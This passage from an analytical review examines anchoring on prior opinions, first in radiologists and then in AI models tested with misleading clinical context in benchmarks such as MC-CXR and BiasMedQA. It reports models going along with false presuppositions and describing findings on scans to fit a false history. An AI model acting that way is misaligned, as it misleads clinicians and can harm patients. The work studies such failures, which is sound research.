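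The obvious alternative explanation is that some abnormalities are hard to see, and two radiologists who have never communicated will both miss them. Suppose that 10% of abnormalities are hard, and that radiologists miss 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, or 12.5% overall. The abnormalities that the first radiologist missed are mostly hard ones, so a second radiologist who never sees the first report will miss 53% of them. The first report had no effect, but comparing 53% with 12.5% could suggest that it more than quadrupled the second radiologist's error rate.

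Reviewers who know how a case turned out tend to underestimate this difficulty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a 1993 study in which reviewers read earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they read blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. A reviewer who can now plainly see the abnormality may look for a mental lapse to explain why two colleagues missed it.

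*Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* (Lange, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) avoided some of these problems by using biopsies to establish the truth. It covered 216 bone biopsies from patients who had at least two types of scan in the preceding six months. When an MRI scan came first and either missed a cancer or wrongly suggested one, the CT report that followed always made the same mistake. X-rays seemed to have much less influence. When they came first, they missed 75% of cancers, but only 30% of the CT scans and 7% of the MRI scans that followed those misses were also wrong.

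Lange and colleagues suggest that radiologists defer more to an earlier scan when they consider that type of scan more accurate. This is plausible, but we would expect much the same pattern simply because some cancers are harder to see. MRI caught 92% of the cancers, compared with 74% for CT and 31% for X-rays. A cancer missed on MRI is therefore likely to be missed on CT as well, while one missed on an X-ray may be obvious on either. The numbers are also very small, as only 29 CT scans followed an MRI, and the reported sensitivity implies that those scans missed just four cancers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between scans that followed another type and scans that did not.

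Lange and colleagues also cite earlier X-ray studies in which radiologists were more likely to miss a significant abnormality if they read a negative prior report before looking at the images. That comparison is more useful than any count of repeated errors, because the order in which a radiologist reads the report and the image doesn't affect how hard the abnormality is to see.

### Checking a trainee's draft

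In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a preliminary report, which a consultant (a fully qualified specialist) then checks. A study by Nanapragasam and colleagues, reported by Radiology Business, examined 100 consecutive cases from a discrepancy forum, a meeting where radiologists review reports that turned out to be wrong. Trainees had drafted 18% of the neuroradiology service's reports but 52% of the erroneous ones. A trainee's draft checked by a consultant was therefore about 4.9 times as likely to be among the erroneous reports as one a consultant had written alone.

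The difference is far too large to be chance. It is also surprising, because two people had looked at each drafted scan. If drafted and undrafted scans were equally difficult and the consultant read both with equal care, having a second reader should have reduced the errors. Nanapragasam and colleagues attribute the excess errors to confirmation bias, describing a "biasing effect" of the trainee's report.

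But the scans were probably not equally difficult. Out-of-hours scans made up 18% of the service's work and 36% of its errors, and the patients who need a brain scan at night are often the sickest. Out-of-hours work can't be the whole explanation, since at least 16 of the 52 erroneous drafted reports must have come from normal working hours. Trainees may also receive different kinds of scans during the day, and colleagues may be more willing to send a trainee's case to the forum because it is useful for teaching. The study did not have consultants read the same scans with and without the drafts, which would have removed all of these differences.

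Even if the draft itself affects the consultant's reading, the cause may not be anchoring. The consultant might give the draft too much weight while studying the scan, which is anchoring, or might choose to spend half as long on the scan because someone has already read it, and so overlook something the draft never mentions. Total errors can't distinguish these two explanations, but the type of error could help. Anchoring should mostly produce errors that agree with something the trainee wrote, such as a wrong diagnosis, while haste should also produce errors in parts of the scan the trainee didn't mention.

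Consultants change few words in drafts. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared drafts with final versions for 78,625 reports and found an average of 4.1 changed words per report. For X-rays, the average was 0.2, so consultants must have left at least about four in five drafts unchanged. This could be because they defer too readily, or because they check carefully and their trainees are good at reading X-rays.

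### A label that changed which tests doctors ordered

The largest study of anchoring on an earlier opinion comes from emergency medicine. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that can kill. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

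Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for differences between the patients:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

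Doctors tested for embolism about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure. The last row is a rough check on whether this was justified. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure turned out to have an embolism about as often as the others, so testing them less looks like a mistake. In the unadjusted counts, doctors in the emergency department caught 2 of the 43 embolisms eventually diagnosed in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, and 231 of the 1,081 in the other patients.

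The study was observational. Patients with the label had more severe heart failure, and fewer of them had a fast heartbeat or low oxygen, both of which can point to a clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but not for everything a doctor can see at the bedside, such as swelling in both legs. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart again" probably told the doctor too, so the doctor may have been influenced by the patient rather than the note. The 30-day figures are also uncertain enough to be compatible with a risk of embolism about a fifth lower in the labelled group, although that would still be a smaller difference than the one in testing.

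The study measured which tests emergency doctors ordered, not how radiologists read images. A radiologist always has an image that could correct a first impression, but a doctor who never orders the scan does not, so we can't use the size of this effect to estimate the effect in radiology. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed embolism diagnoses even in emergency departments.

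## Testing models that read an image together with clinical text

The studies of radiologists do not report how often false context overturns a reading that was right without it. This is easier to measure in a vision-language model, because a researcher can show it the same X-ray many times with different text and it has no memory of earlier attempts. In some of these tests, misleading text overturns most of a model's correct answers. Whether that counts as anchoring depends on how well the model could read the X-ray without the text, and most of the models read it badly.

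### Building the test

The experimenter keeps the image and question fixed and changes only the context. The model receives each image once with no context, once with reliable context, and once with the same context altered to point to a different diagnosis. The reliable version is a control, since adding any text might change some answers.

In MC-CXR, Lee and colleagues score the results with two measures:

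switch-to-wrong rate = (cases right from the image alone but wrong with the context) / (cases right from the image alone)

context-aligned error rate = (switched cases in which the wrong answer is the one the context implied) / (all switched cases)

Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays correctly. With a false note attached, it gets 40 of them wrong, and in 30 of those 40 it gives the note's diagnosis. Its switch-to-wrong rate is 40% and its context-aligned error rate is 75%. Counting only the cases the model first got right leaves out errors it would have made anyway. The context-aligned rate then separates a pull towards the note from mere confusion. A model that switched at random among 12 possible answers would land on the implied one in only one switch out of 11, or 9%. (The real figure for a confused model should be somewhat higher, because the experimenter picks a plausible wrong answer.)

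### What MC-CXR found

Lee and colleagues took 240 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. For each X-ray, a radiologist determined the correct finding, overruling the existing label in 26 cases, and chose a plausible wrong one. The radiologist then rewrote the indication, the prior report and a preliminary note to point to the wrong finding, but left details such as side and severity unchanged. The misleading visual context was either an earlier X-ray from a different patient who had the wrong finding or an arrow on the current X-ray that pointed away from the abnormality. Including the reliable versions and the image-only questions, the test had 2,522 items. For each item, the model had to pick one of 12 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture or no finding.

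Ten models took the test in 2026. Three were commercial (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and seven were open models that anyone can download, including two built for medical use. These are the averages across the ten:

| Context | Switch-to-wrong rate, reliable version | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading version | Context-aligned error rate, misleading version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
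| Prior report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

When the ten models switched answers under misleading text, they usually switched to the finding it implied (713 of 956 switches, or 74.6%). Under misleading visual context, they did so in 78 of 443 switches (17.6%). Every model showed this gap, and it remained large when Lee and colleagues left out the preliminary notes. With the notes, the models changed roughly 65% of all initially correct answers to the note's diagnosis.

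We would expect a sensible reader to rank the three texts in this order, because a preliminary note describes the current X-ray, a prior report describes an older one, and an indication may only express a suspicion. But the texts also differ in how formal and assertive they are. Lee and colleagues did not vary these qualities separately, so the models may have responded to tone instead.

The gap between text and visual context is weaker evidence that the models favour words than it seems. An earlier X-ray can bias a model towards pneumonia, for example, only if the model recognises pneumonia in it. The models identified the finding on the current X-ray in just 8% to 36% of cases, so they may often have missed the finding on the misleading X-rays too. Lee and colleagues had a radiologist check that those X-rays showed the wrong finding, but they did not measure how well the models could recognise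 it on its own.

### Switches that misleading text did not cause

Reliable context also made the models abandon correct answers, in 28.8% of cases on average. An arrow pointing at the abnormality had this effect in 42.4% of cases. Some of the effect of misleading context must therefore come from adding any context at all. Misleading context made the models abandon correct answers more often than reliable context did, by about 14 percentage points for indications, 33 for prior reports and 65 for preliminary notes.

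That subtraction is rough, because the reliable texts did not all imply the correct answer. Nearly all of the indications and all of the prior reports were the patients' real ones, and an accurate report on last year's X-ray may describe a problem that has since cleared up. A model that switches to that problem is responding to the text, so the switch isn't noise. The reliable preliminary notes had the opposite flaw of revealing the correct answer, because the radiologist based them on the final report for the same X-ray. The models still lost 13.3% of their correct answers when given these notes.

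The models' overall accuracy also suggests that many answers changed more or less at random. Misleading indications overturned 45.6% of the correct answers, but average accuracy over all 240 cases fell only from 23.7% to 18.2%. It would have fallen to about 14% if the models had gained no new correct answers. So they must have corrected some of their wrong answers, and an indication rewritten to suggest the wrong finding is unlikely to have helped them do that.

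Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, measured this kind of instability in two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They asked each model questions about medical images, then put the reasoning it had written back into the prompt as evidence. This added no new information, but it changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's. Rewording the same reasoning changed only 1.7% and 2.8%, so the presence of the text mattered much more than its wording. The radiologists who reread X-rays for signs of bronchiolitis also sometimes changed their answers without new information.

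### Lucky guesses and one-letter answers

The switch-to-wrong rate counts every correct image-only answer as a correct reading of the image, but weak models choosing among 12 options often just guess correctly. GPT-5.5 was right from the image alone in 73 of 240 cases. If it read some images correctly and guessed evenly among the 12 labels for the rest, it read about 58 correctly and guessed on about 182, getting about 15 of those right by chance. So in about a fifth of its correct cases, there was no correct reading for the clinical context to overturn. Llama 3.2 got 20 right, the number expected from guessing alone.

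Asking the same question several times would remove some of the lucky guesses. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, a study of sycophancy in which a user keeps insisting on the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question and sometimes attaches a fake prescription. They repeated their main comparisons on only the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. A model guessing at random would pass that screen on about one question in 64. But the screen doesn't catch a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), one version of LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every one of more than 2,500 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays.

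MC-CXR's answer key is also uncertain in places. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases and firmly confirmed the correct finding in 43. Some labels also overlap. Pneumonia often shows up as consolidation, and consolidation is a kind of lung opacity, but all three are separate options. If the correct answer is "consolidation", a model that switches to "lung opacity" after reading a note is marked wrong, even though a doctor might see little difference between the two.

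The format of the answers probably matters too. Models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not decline to answer, name two findings, or point out that the note and the image disagreed, as a radiologist would when rejecting a trainee's draft. The open models could produce at most eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and the commercial ones ran with minimal reasoning, so they had little or no room to compare the image with the text before answering. Instructions also affect the models' behaviour, as Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 switched less when they told it to prefer the image when it conflicted with the text.

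A single-letter answer also doesn't show how much the model's judgement changed. A model that gives edema a 40% chance and pneumonia 38% will switch answers after a small shift toward pneumonia, while a model whose probability for edema drops from 95% to 55% will still answer edema. The switch rate is therefore only an indirect measure of how much weight the model gives the context.

### Swapping one patient's text for another's

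Restrepo and colleagues used an easier task. Their 1,000 chest X-rays were half normal and half abnormal, and the model only had to say which. To create a conflict, they replaced the text with that of a patient from the other half, or replaced the image in the same way. The results for two commercial models and one open one were:

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
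| Image and matching text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Original image, swapped text | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Swapped image, original text | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Restrepo and colleagues conclude that text dominates because scores collapse in the fourth row but stay stable in the fifth. The conclusion is right for these models, but the two rows show the same result. In both, the model receives an image from one half of the patients and text from the other half. An answer is scored as correct in the fourth row if it matches the image, and in the fifth if it matches the text. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, the two scores have to add up to about 1, and they do for all three models.

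It is also unclear what text the models were given. The paper formally defines it as the indication and history, but elsewhere describes it as the radiology report on the X-ray, and the swap uses another patient's report. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same method, used radiology reports and noted that some were inconclusive.

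The difference matters because the labels marking X-rays as abnormal come from those reports. GPT-5 should have recovered the label almost every time from a complete report, but scored much lower than 0.83 if given only the reason for the scan. Its score of 0.83 suggests the text was something in between, perhaps reports with parts missing. If the text did come from reports, a model that followed it was relying on the reading of a radiologist who had seen the X-ray, which is usually sensible.

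Restrepo and colleagues also report a "negative flip rate", the share of correct answers that become wrong after the swap. Their formula divides by the number of answers that were correct before it, but their figures cannot have come from this formula. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 65 of every 83 correct answers became wrong. Its rate should therefore be at least 0.78, but the paper reports 0.619.

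In 2025, Restrepo and colleagues divided by all cases, including those the model got wrong from the start. This denominator fits Gemini 3 Pro's reported rate of 0.660, which is the difference between 0.83 and 0.17. It nearly fits GPT-5's rate of 0.619, which is slightly below 0.65, the smallest value possible with this denominator. Dividing by only the cases Gemini initially got right raises its rate to about 80%.

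Even with the right denominator, the negative flip rate is not comparable with MC-CXR's switch-to-wrong rate. MC-CXR's rate is calculated over answers that were correct from the image alone, while the negative flip rate is calculated over answers that were correct with the image and matching text together. Many of those answers were probably correct because of the text, so when one becomes wrong after the text changes, the model may never have been able to answer correctly from the X-ray alone.

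### How far a weak reader should follow the text

A fall from 0.83 to 0.18 looks like an extreme case of anchoring. But GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the image and 83% of the time from the text, and nobody told it that the text might belong to someone else. Suppose it treats the two as independent and gets a plain "normal" or "abnormal" from each. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the text are

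(0.83 / 0.17) / (0.67 / 0.33) = 2.4

or about 71% to 29%. The best policy is then to follow the text in every conflict. A reader who did so would score 0.83 with matching text and 0.17 with swapped text, almost exactly as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did. Qwen2-VL is an even clearer case. It scored 0.50 from images alone, which is chance, so it had no useful reading of the image to abandon.

A careful reader could do a little better by weighing the strength of the evidence in each case, relying on the image when the film is clear and the text is vague. An ideal reader with GPT-5's two accuracies would score about 0.85 with matching text and 0.25 with swapped text, under the usual assumptions of signal-detection theory. GPT-5 scored 0.83 and 0.18. By this standard, it followed the swapped text in about seven cases out of 100 in which it should have relied on the image. That could be anchoring, but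 it is a small part of the 65-point fall.

Even those seven cases depend on the assumption that errors in the text are independent of errors in the model's reading of the image. If the text came from a report on the same film, the errors are probably correlated, because a faint abnormality is hard for both the radiologist and the model to detect. The image then adds less information beyond the text. At a correlation of about 0.46 among patients with the same diagnosis, the best policy would be to ignore the image.

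MC-CXR allows a similar check. GPT-5.5's accuracy over all 240 cases was 30.4% from the image alone:

| Text added | Accuracy with reliable text | Accuracy with misleading text | Share of texts that must be reliable for the text to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 37.1% | 27.9% | 27% |
| Prior report | 41.2% | 15.4% | 58% |
| Preliminary note | 70.8% | 10.8% | 33% |

The last column gives the point at which the gains from reliable text equal the losses from misleading text. GPT-5.5 performs better with the preliminary notes than without them if more than about a third are reliable. The share is surely higher in most hospitals, although few of their notes would reveal the answer as completely as MC-CXR's reliable ones. GPT-5.5's heavy use of notes would therefore usually help it, and the benchmark provided no way to identify the false ones. The experts who received invented bronchiolitis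 histories also had no way to tell that the histories were false.

This doesn't rule out anchoring. A good reader would follow the note when the film is ambiguous and overrule it when the film is clear. The cases a model got right from the image alone should include most of the clear ones, so an average switch-to-wrong rate of 78.1% is suspiciously high. To tell whether the models were anchoring, we would need to know how confident each one was before it saw the note, and a single-letter answer doesn't show that.

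Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, show how to do this when a model's probabilities are available. They gave four small open models a question, an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They also measured each model's preference with the image alone, with the passage alone and with neither. From these they predicted its preference when it had both:

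preference for the text's answer = starting preference + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

Preferences are measured in log odds. The evidence from a source is how far it shifts the model's preference when it is the only source present. Each source's weight is how much of that shift remains when the sources conflict. If both weights are 1, the model combines the sources as Bayes' rule would for independent evidence. If the text weight is higher than the image weight, the model favours text more than the strength of the evidence explains, which is close to the definition of anchoring.

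Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases in which they had blurred only the image or scrambled only the passage. They then used the formula to predict the models' preferences when both were degraded, and it explained 69% to 86% of the variation. On clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images, but they could still follow the text because the text evidence was so much stronger. The other two weighted the sources about equally or moderately favoured text.

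A model can therefore follow misleading text most of the time and still give it too little weight. These results come from documents and everyday photographs, and larger models may behave differently from the four tested. But GPT-5's accuracies in the chest X-ray test imply that the text evidence was about 2.2 times as strong as the image evidence, well inside the range Barua and colleagues found.

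The same behaviour would be a much worse mistake for a skilled X-ray reader. Lotfinia and colleagues gave 200 chest X-ray questions to two radiologists, who answered 86.0% and 82.0% correctly, and to open models, which scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. With swapped text, an ideal reader who had the same text as GPT-5 and was right 84% of the time from the image would score about 0.52 instead of 0.25, so a radiologist who scored 0.18 would be badly anchored.

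Lotfinia and colleagues also show that the models' correct answers depend only loosely on the image. They kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. The three general-purpose and medical models that used the image at all kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. When the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one, these models still changed 22% to 26% of their originally correct answers. These changes occurred without misleading text, so a test that adds such text starts from readings that are already unstable.

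### Old reports about knees and wrists

An irrelevant report is a cleaner test because it deserves almost no weight, however badly the model reads images. Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five old reports for each patient: a brain MRI, a CT of the abdomen and pelvis, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. The old reports were all normal if the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. The models received up to five of these reports along with the current image and its matching text.

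GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 with all five, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Some of the open models dropped much more, including LLaVA 1.5, which fell from 0.79 to 0.66. Medical training did not reliably prevent this, as MedGemma 1.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, although an older MedGemma fell only from 0.84 to 0.80.

The larger drops are hard to explain as sensible use of evidence. The earlier chest X-ray report has some relevance, since a patient whose lungs were abnormal six months ago may still have a problem, but a normal wrist is not evidence that the lungs are clear. It is less certain that the models were anchoring on these reports. The extra text might have disrupted their answers regardless of its content, and on a yes-or-no question every wrong answer matches the misleading reports. Adding old reports that agreed with the current diagnosis would have separated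 the two explanations, because anchoring would raise accuracy and disruption would lower it.

The two commercial models' resistance doesn't show that they relied on the image, either. They still had the current text, which usually pointed to the correct answer, so they could do well just by recognising which text described the current examination.

### Clearer images and longer answers

A more recent test let a commercial model reason and answer in sentences. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, compared GPT-5.4 with Neuro-VL, a model they had trained on nearly a million brain and head scans. They used 246 brain MRI studies that showed either a glioma (a kind of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood). Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true diagnosis.

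Zhao and colleagues supplied the misleading diagnosis in two ways. They either built it into the question, for example by asking about "the patient's infarct" when the scan showed a tumour, or they put misleading clinical context before a neutral request to review the scan. The context described symptoms, supposed earlier findings or a suspected diagnosis, and the ranges below cover these three types:

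| Success rate | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in the question | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis in the question | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Context suggesting the correct diagnosis | 98.4–99.2% | 93.5–98.4% |
| Context suggesting the wrong diagnosis | 86.6–95.9% | 70.3–86.2% |

GPT-5.4 did far worse when the question contained the wrong diagnosis. A question about "the patient's infarct" presupposes an infarct, so a model that describes one may be going along with the user, which is closer to sycophancy than to anchoring. The neutral request is the better test of anchoring. Misleading context hurt performance much less with that request, and GPT-5.4 still reached a compatible diagnosis in at least 70% of cases.

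This is far from the result in MC-CXR, where models lost 78.1% of their correct answers when given misleading notes. A newer model can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5. The extra reasoning and longer answers may have helped, but the task was probably also easier, with two broad categories of disease instead of 12 overlapping labels. The context was often weaker too, because a list of symptoms doesn't name a diagnosis the way a preliminary note does. Measuring how much each of these factors mattered would require running the same model on the same scans and changing one factor at a time.

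Some of GPT-5.4's errors resemble those of the experts in the bronchiolitis experiment, who reported features to match the history. Given a history of fever and neurological symptoms, the model described something like a collection of pus on a normal MRI. Given a history of worsening symptoms and a new seizure, it described an infarct as if it were a mass. A doctor who relied on such an answer could count the history twice, once directly and once through the model's description of the image.

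Neuro-VL resisted misleading context better, but its training included both a huge number of scans and examples of correcting false assumptions in users' questions. We can't tell from the comparison whether this was because it read the scans better or because it had learned to challenge the user. The commercial models in all of these tests date from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer models may read images much better, and if they do, a high switch-to-wrong rate would be stronger evidence of anchoring in them than it is in GPT-5.5.

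## Testing models on written clinical cases

The main weakness of the X-ray tests was that most of the models could hardly read the X-rays. Written cases avoid this problem because someone has already put the findings into words, which models read well. If a model can answer a case correctly but still follows a false hint, the error is harder to attribute to misreading the findings.

### Adding a false hint to an exam question

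The usual method takes a multiple-choice question from a medical exam, adds a sentence that favours a wrong answer, and counts the points the model loses. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, used it to build BiasMedQA, an early test of this kind. They took 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and wrote seven hints, each meant to imitate a different bias. These are the three that did the most damage across six models, and the one that did the least:

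| Bias | What the added sentence tells the model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Most of your colleagues believe the answer is X | 24.9% |
| Frequency | Doctors most often diagnose this as X | 18.2% |
| Recency | You recently diagnosed a similar patient with X | 12.9% |
| Confirmation | You are initially confident that the answer is X | 8.1% |

The paper does not consistently distinguish percentage points from relative losses, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures. The accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the six models, fell from 72.7% to 62.7% with the frequency hint but barely changed with the confirmation hint. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.9% with the false-consensus hint, about the level expected from guessing.

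None of the seven hints is called "anchoring". The confirmation hint comes closest, since it gives the model a first impression, and it had the least effect. The two most damaging hints report what other doctors think. A doctor who learned that most colleagues favoured another answer would be right to reconsider, because their opinions are real evidence. But every hint in BiasMedQA was false, so a model that gave colleagues' opinions sensible weight could only lose points.

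A patient's real history misleads differently from BiasMedQA's hints, which mostly just name an answer without adding any facts about the patient. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring with a patient with known epilepsy who collapses and whose ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) shows complete heart block. A model that answers "seizure" gives the epilepsy, a true and relevant fact, more weight than the ECG, which is better evidence. Schmidgall and colleagues call their BiasMedQA examples somewhat simplistic and expect models to do even worse with the subtler biases of real practice. They may be right, but a blunt assertion of the wrong answer could also mislead a model more than a true history would.

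### A misleading fact and a confident expert

Dietrich (2026) applied the method to radiology. Ten models answered 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board exam, half of them text only and half with images. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. As RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* explains, the anchoring prompt introduced a salient but misleading fact, the authority prompt made a confident, expert-sounding statement, and the complexity prompt suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable. The average scores were:

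| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On text questions, the misleading fact lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points, and it may not have overturned any answer the models had learned. Suppose that a model either has learned an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. A score of 84.8% then means that it had learned about 80% of the answers and guessed the rest. If the misleading fact turned every correct guess into a wrong answer and changed nothing else, the score would fall to about 80%, as it did. By the same reckoning, the authority prompt overturned at least a fifth of the learned answers.

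The results look much worse for questions with images. With each of the three prompts, the models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing, so the hints must have steered them away from the right answer. By the same estimate, the models could answer about 46% of these questions without guessing, and the misleading fact made them get more than half of those wrong.

Some of the difference between the two columns is reasonable because, as with GPT-5 and the swapped text on chest X-rays, a weaker reader has more reason to defer. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a source that is right 70% of the time should overrule a model that scores 59.5%, but not one that scores 84.8%. Following the hint is still unjustified when the model can read the image clearly, and average scores can't show how often that happened.

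### Who is speaking, and what they claim

Models seem to defer to a speaker more than they overweight a fact, since the authority prompt lowered their text scores by almost five times as many points as the anchoring prompt did. Dietrich suggests that models treat authoritative wording as a sign of correctness because training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing, and that they may discount a salient but irrelevant detail more easily.

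But the two prompts differ in content as well as speaker. A confident expert can name an answer directly, whereas the model has to work out which answer a misleading fact favours. An expert's statement might therefore lower accuracy more even if the model ignored who made it. Separating the effect of the speaker from that of the content would take four prompts, in which either the expert or an unnamed source states either the fact or the answer. The gap also shrinks to about 5 points on the questions with images, perhaps because there was little accuracy left to lose.

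*ROUNDS* (2026) varied the speaker more directly. Seven models were given the evidence for 1,035 cases over several turns of conversation, followed by misleading advice attributed to either a clinician or a layperson. Every model was less accurate when the advice was attributed to a clinician than to a layperson, by between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points. Although the advice contained no new clinical evidence, some extra trust in a clinician is sensible because a clinician is more likely to know what the findings mean. A difference of 38.2 points is harder to defend, unless that model was poor at diagnosis to begin with.

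The source of a document matters too. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in a study of 20 models by Omar and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health, mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. The two presumably differed in content as well as source, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in ROUNDS.

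These two results bear on whether the models are anchoring or being sycophantic. If a model were only agreeing with its user, it should do so equally whether the user passed on advice from a clinician or a layperson, and a discharge note doesn't give the user's opinion. The models seem to respond to how credible a source looks, which is closer to how a radiologist treats a prior report.

### Keeping the first diagnosis

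In all of these tests, the experimenter supplies the wrong idea. A model can also form its own first impression and then fail to revise it as results come in, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students gave estimates too close to the partial products they had calculated.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to planning long-term treatment. In each round, the model requested test results one at a time and then gave a diagnosis. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues call this "pronounced diagnostic anchoring".

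The figure means little without knowing how the other cases ended:

| First-round diagnosis | Fully correct in round three | Wrong or partly correct in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Wrong or partly correct (323) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

Overall, 58.4% of the third-round diagnoses were wrong. If the models had forgotten their first diagnosis and started again, we would still expect about 58% of the initially wrong diagnoses to end up wrong, and more if some cases were harder or some models weaker than others. The actual figure was 65.6%, so anchoring can explain little of it. Braitsch and colleagues also write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but 65.6% is only a third more than the 49.2% for correct diagnoses.

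The standard for a correct answer also rose with each round. By the third, a model had to name both the disease and its molecular subtype. In one case, 26 of 29 initially correct diagnoses lost their full mark because the models did not give the complete classification. The models had first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and then correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia when the new results arrived, which is the opposite of anchoring.

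Many of the failures began when the models didn't request test results, so giving those results too little weight can't explain them. The models obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, often not requesting the genetic tests. The emergency doctors similarly ordered fewer tests for clots when the triage note mentioned heart failure. But here nobody varied the first impression, so we can't tell whether it caused the models to stop requesting results.

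The models also differed widely in how often they kept a wrong first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

Changing the order of the evidence is a better test, because order should not matter to a reader who has all of it. *CLIMB* (2026) did this with simulated patients who had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings opened the consultation about twice as often as the other one, even though the prompt told it not to stop at one diagnosis. This may be satisfaction of search rather than anchoring. Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes stop looking for others, and a model that did the same would also favour whichever condition came first. *CLIMB* suggests that both errors could arise if the model treats the two diagnoses as rivals, so that evidence for one counts against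 the other.

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to models over several turns. Holding back the diagnostic question until later turns raised the accuracy of a model's first committed answer by up to 62.6%. This shows that models answer too early, but it doesn't show anchoring, because any reader would do better with more of the case. A test for anchoring would compare final diagnoses, based on the whole case, between models that had committed to an early answer and models that had not. Fang and colleagues also found that saving the most striking evidence for later turns prevented a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%, which they attribute to premature commitment.

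Models asked for probabilities can revise their estimates too much. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, an older study of GPT-4, the model's median estimate for a case of possible pneumonia was 72% before a test, 95% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. The reference ranges were 25–42%, 46–65% and 10–19%. GPT-4's starting estimate was much too high, but the model did not stay close to it. After the negative result, it cut the odds to about an eighth, when they should have fallen to about a third. It multiplied the odds by about 7.4 after the positive result, compared with the correct factor of about 2.6.

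### Patients who are sure of the wrong diagnosis

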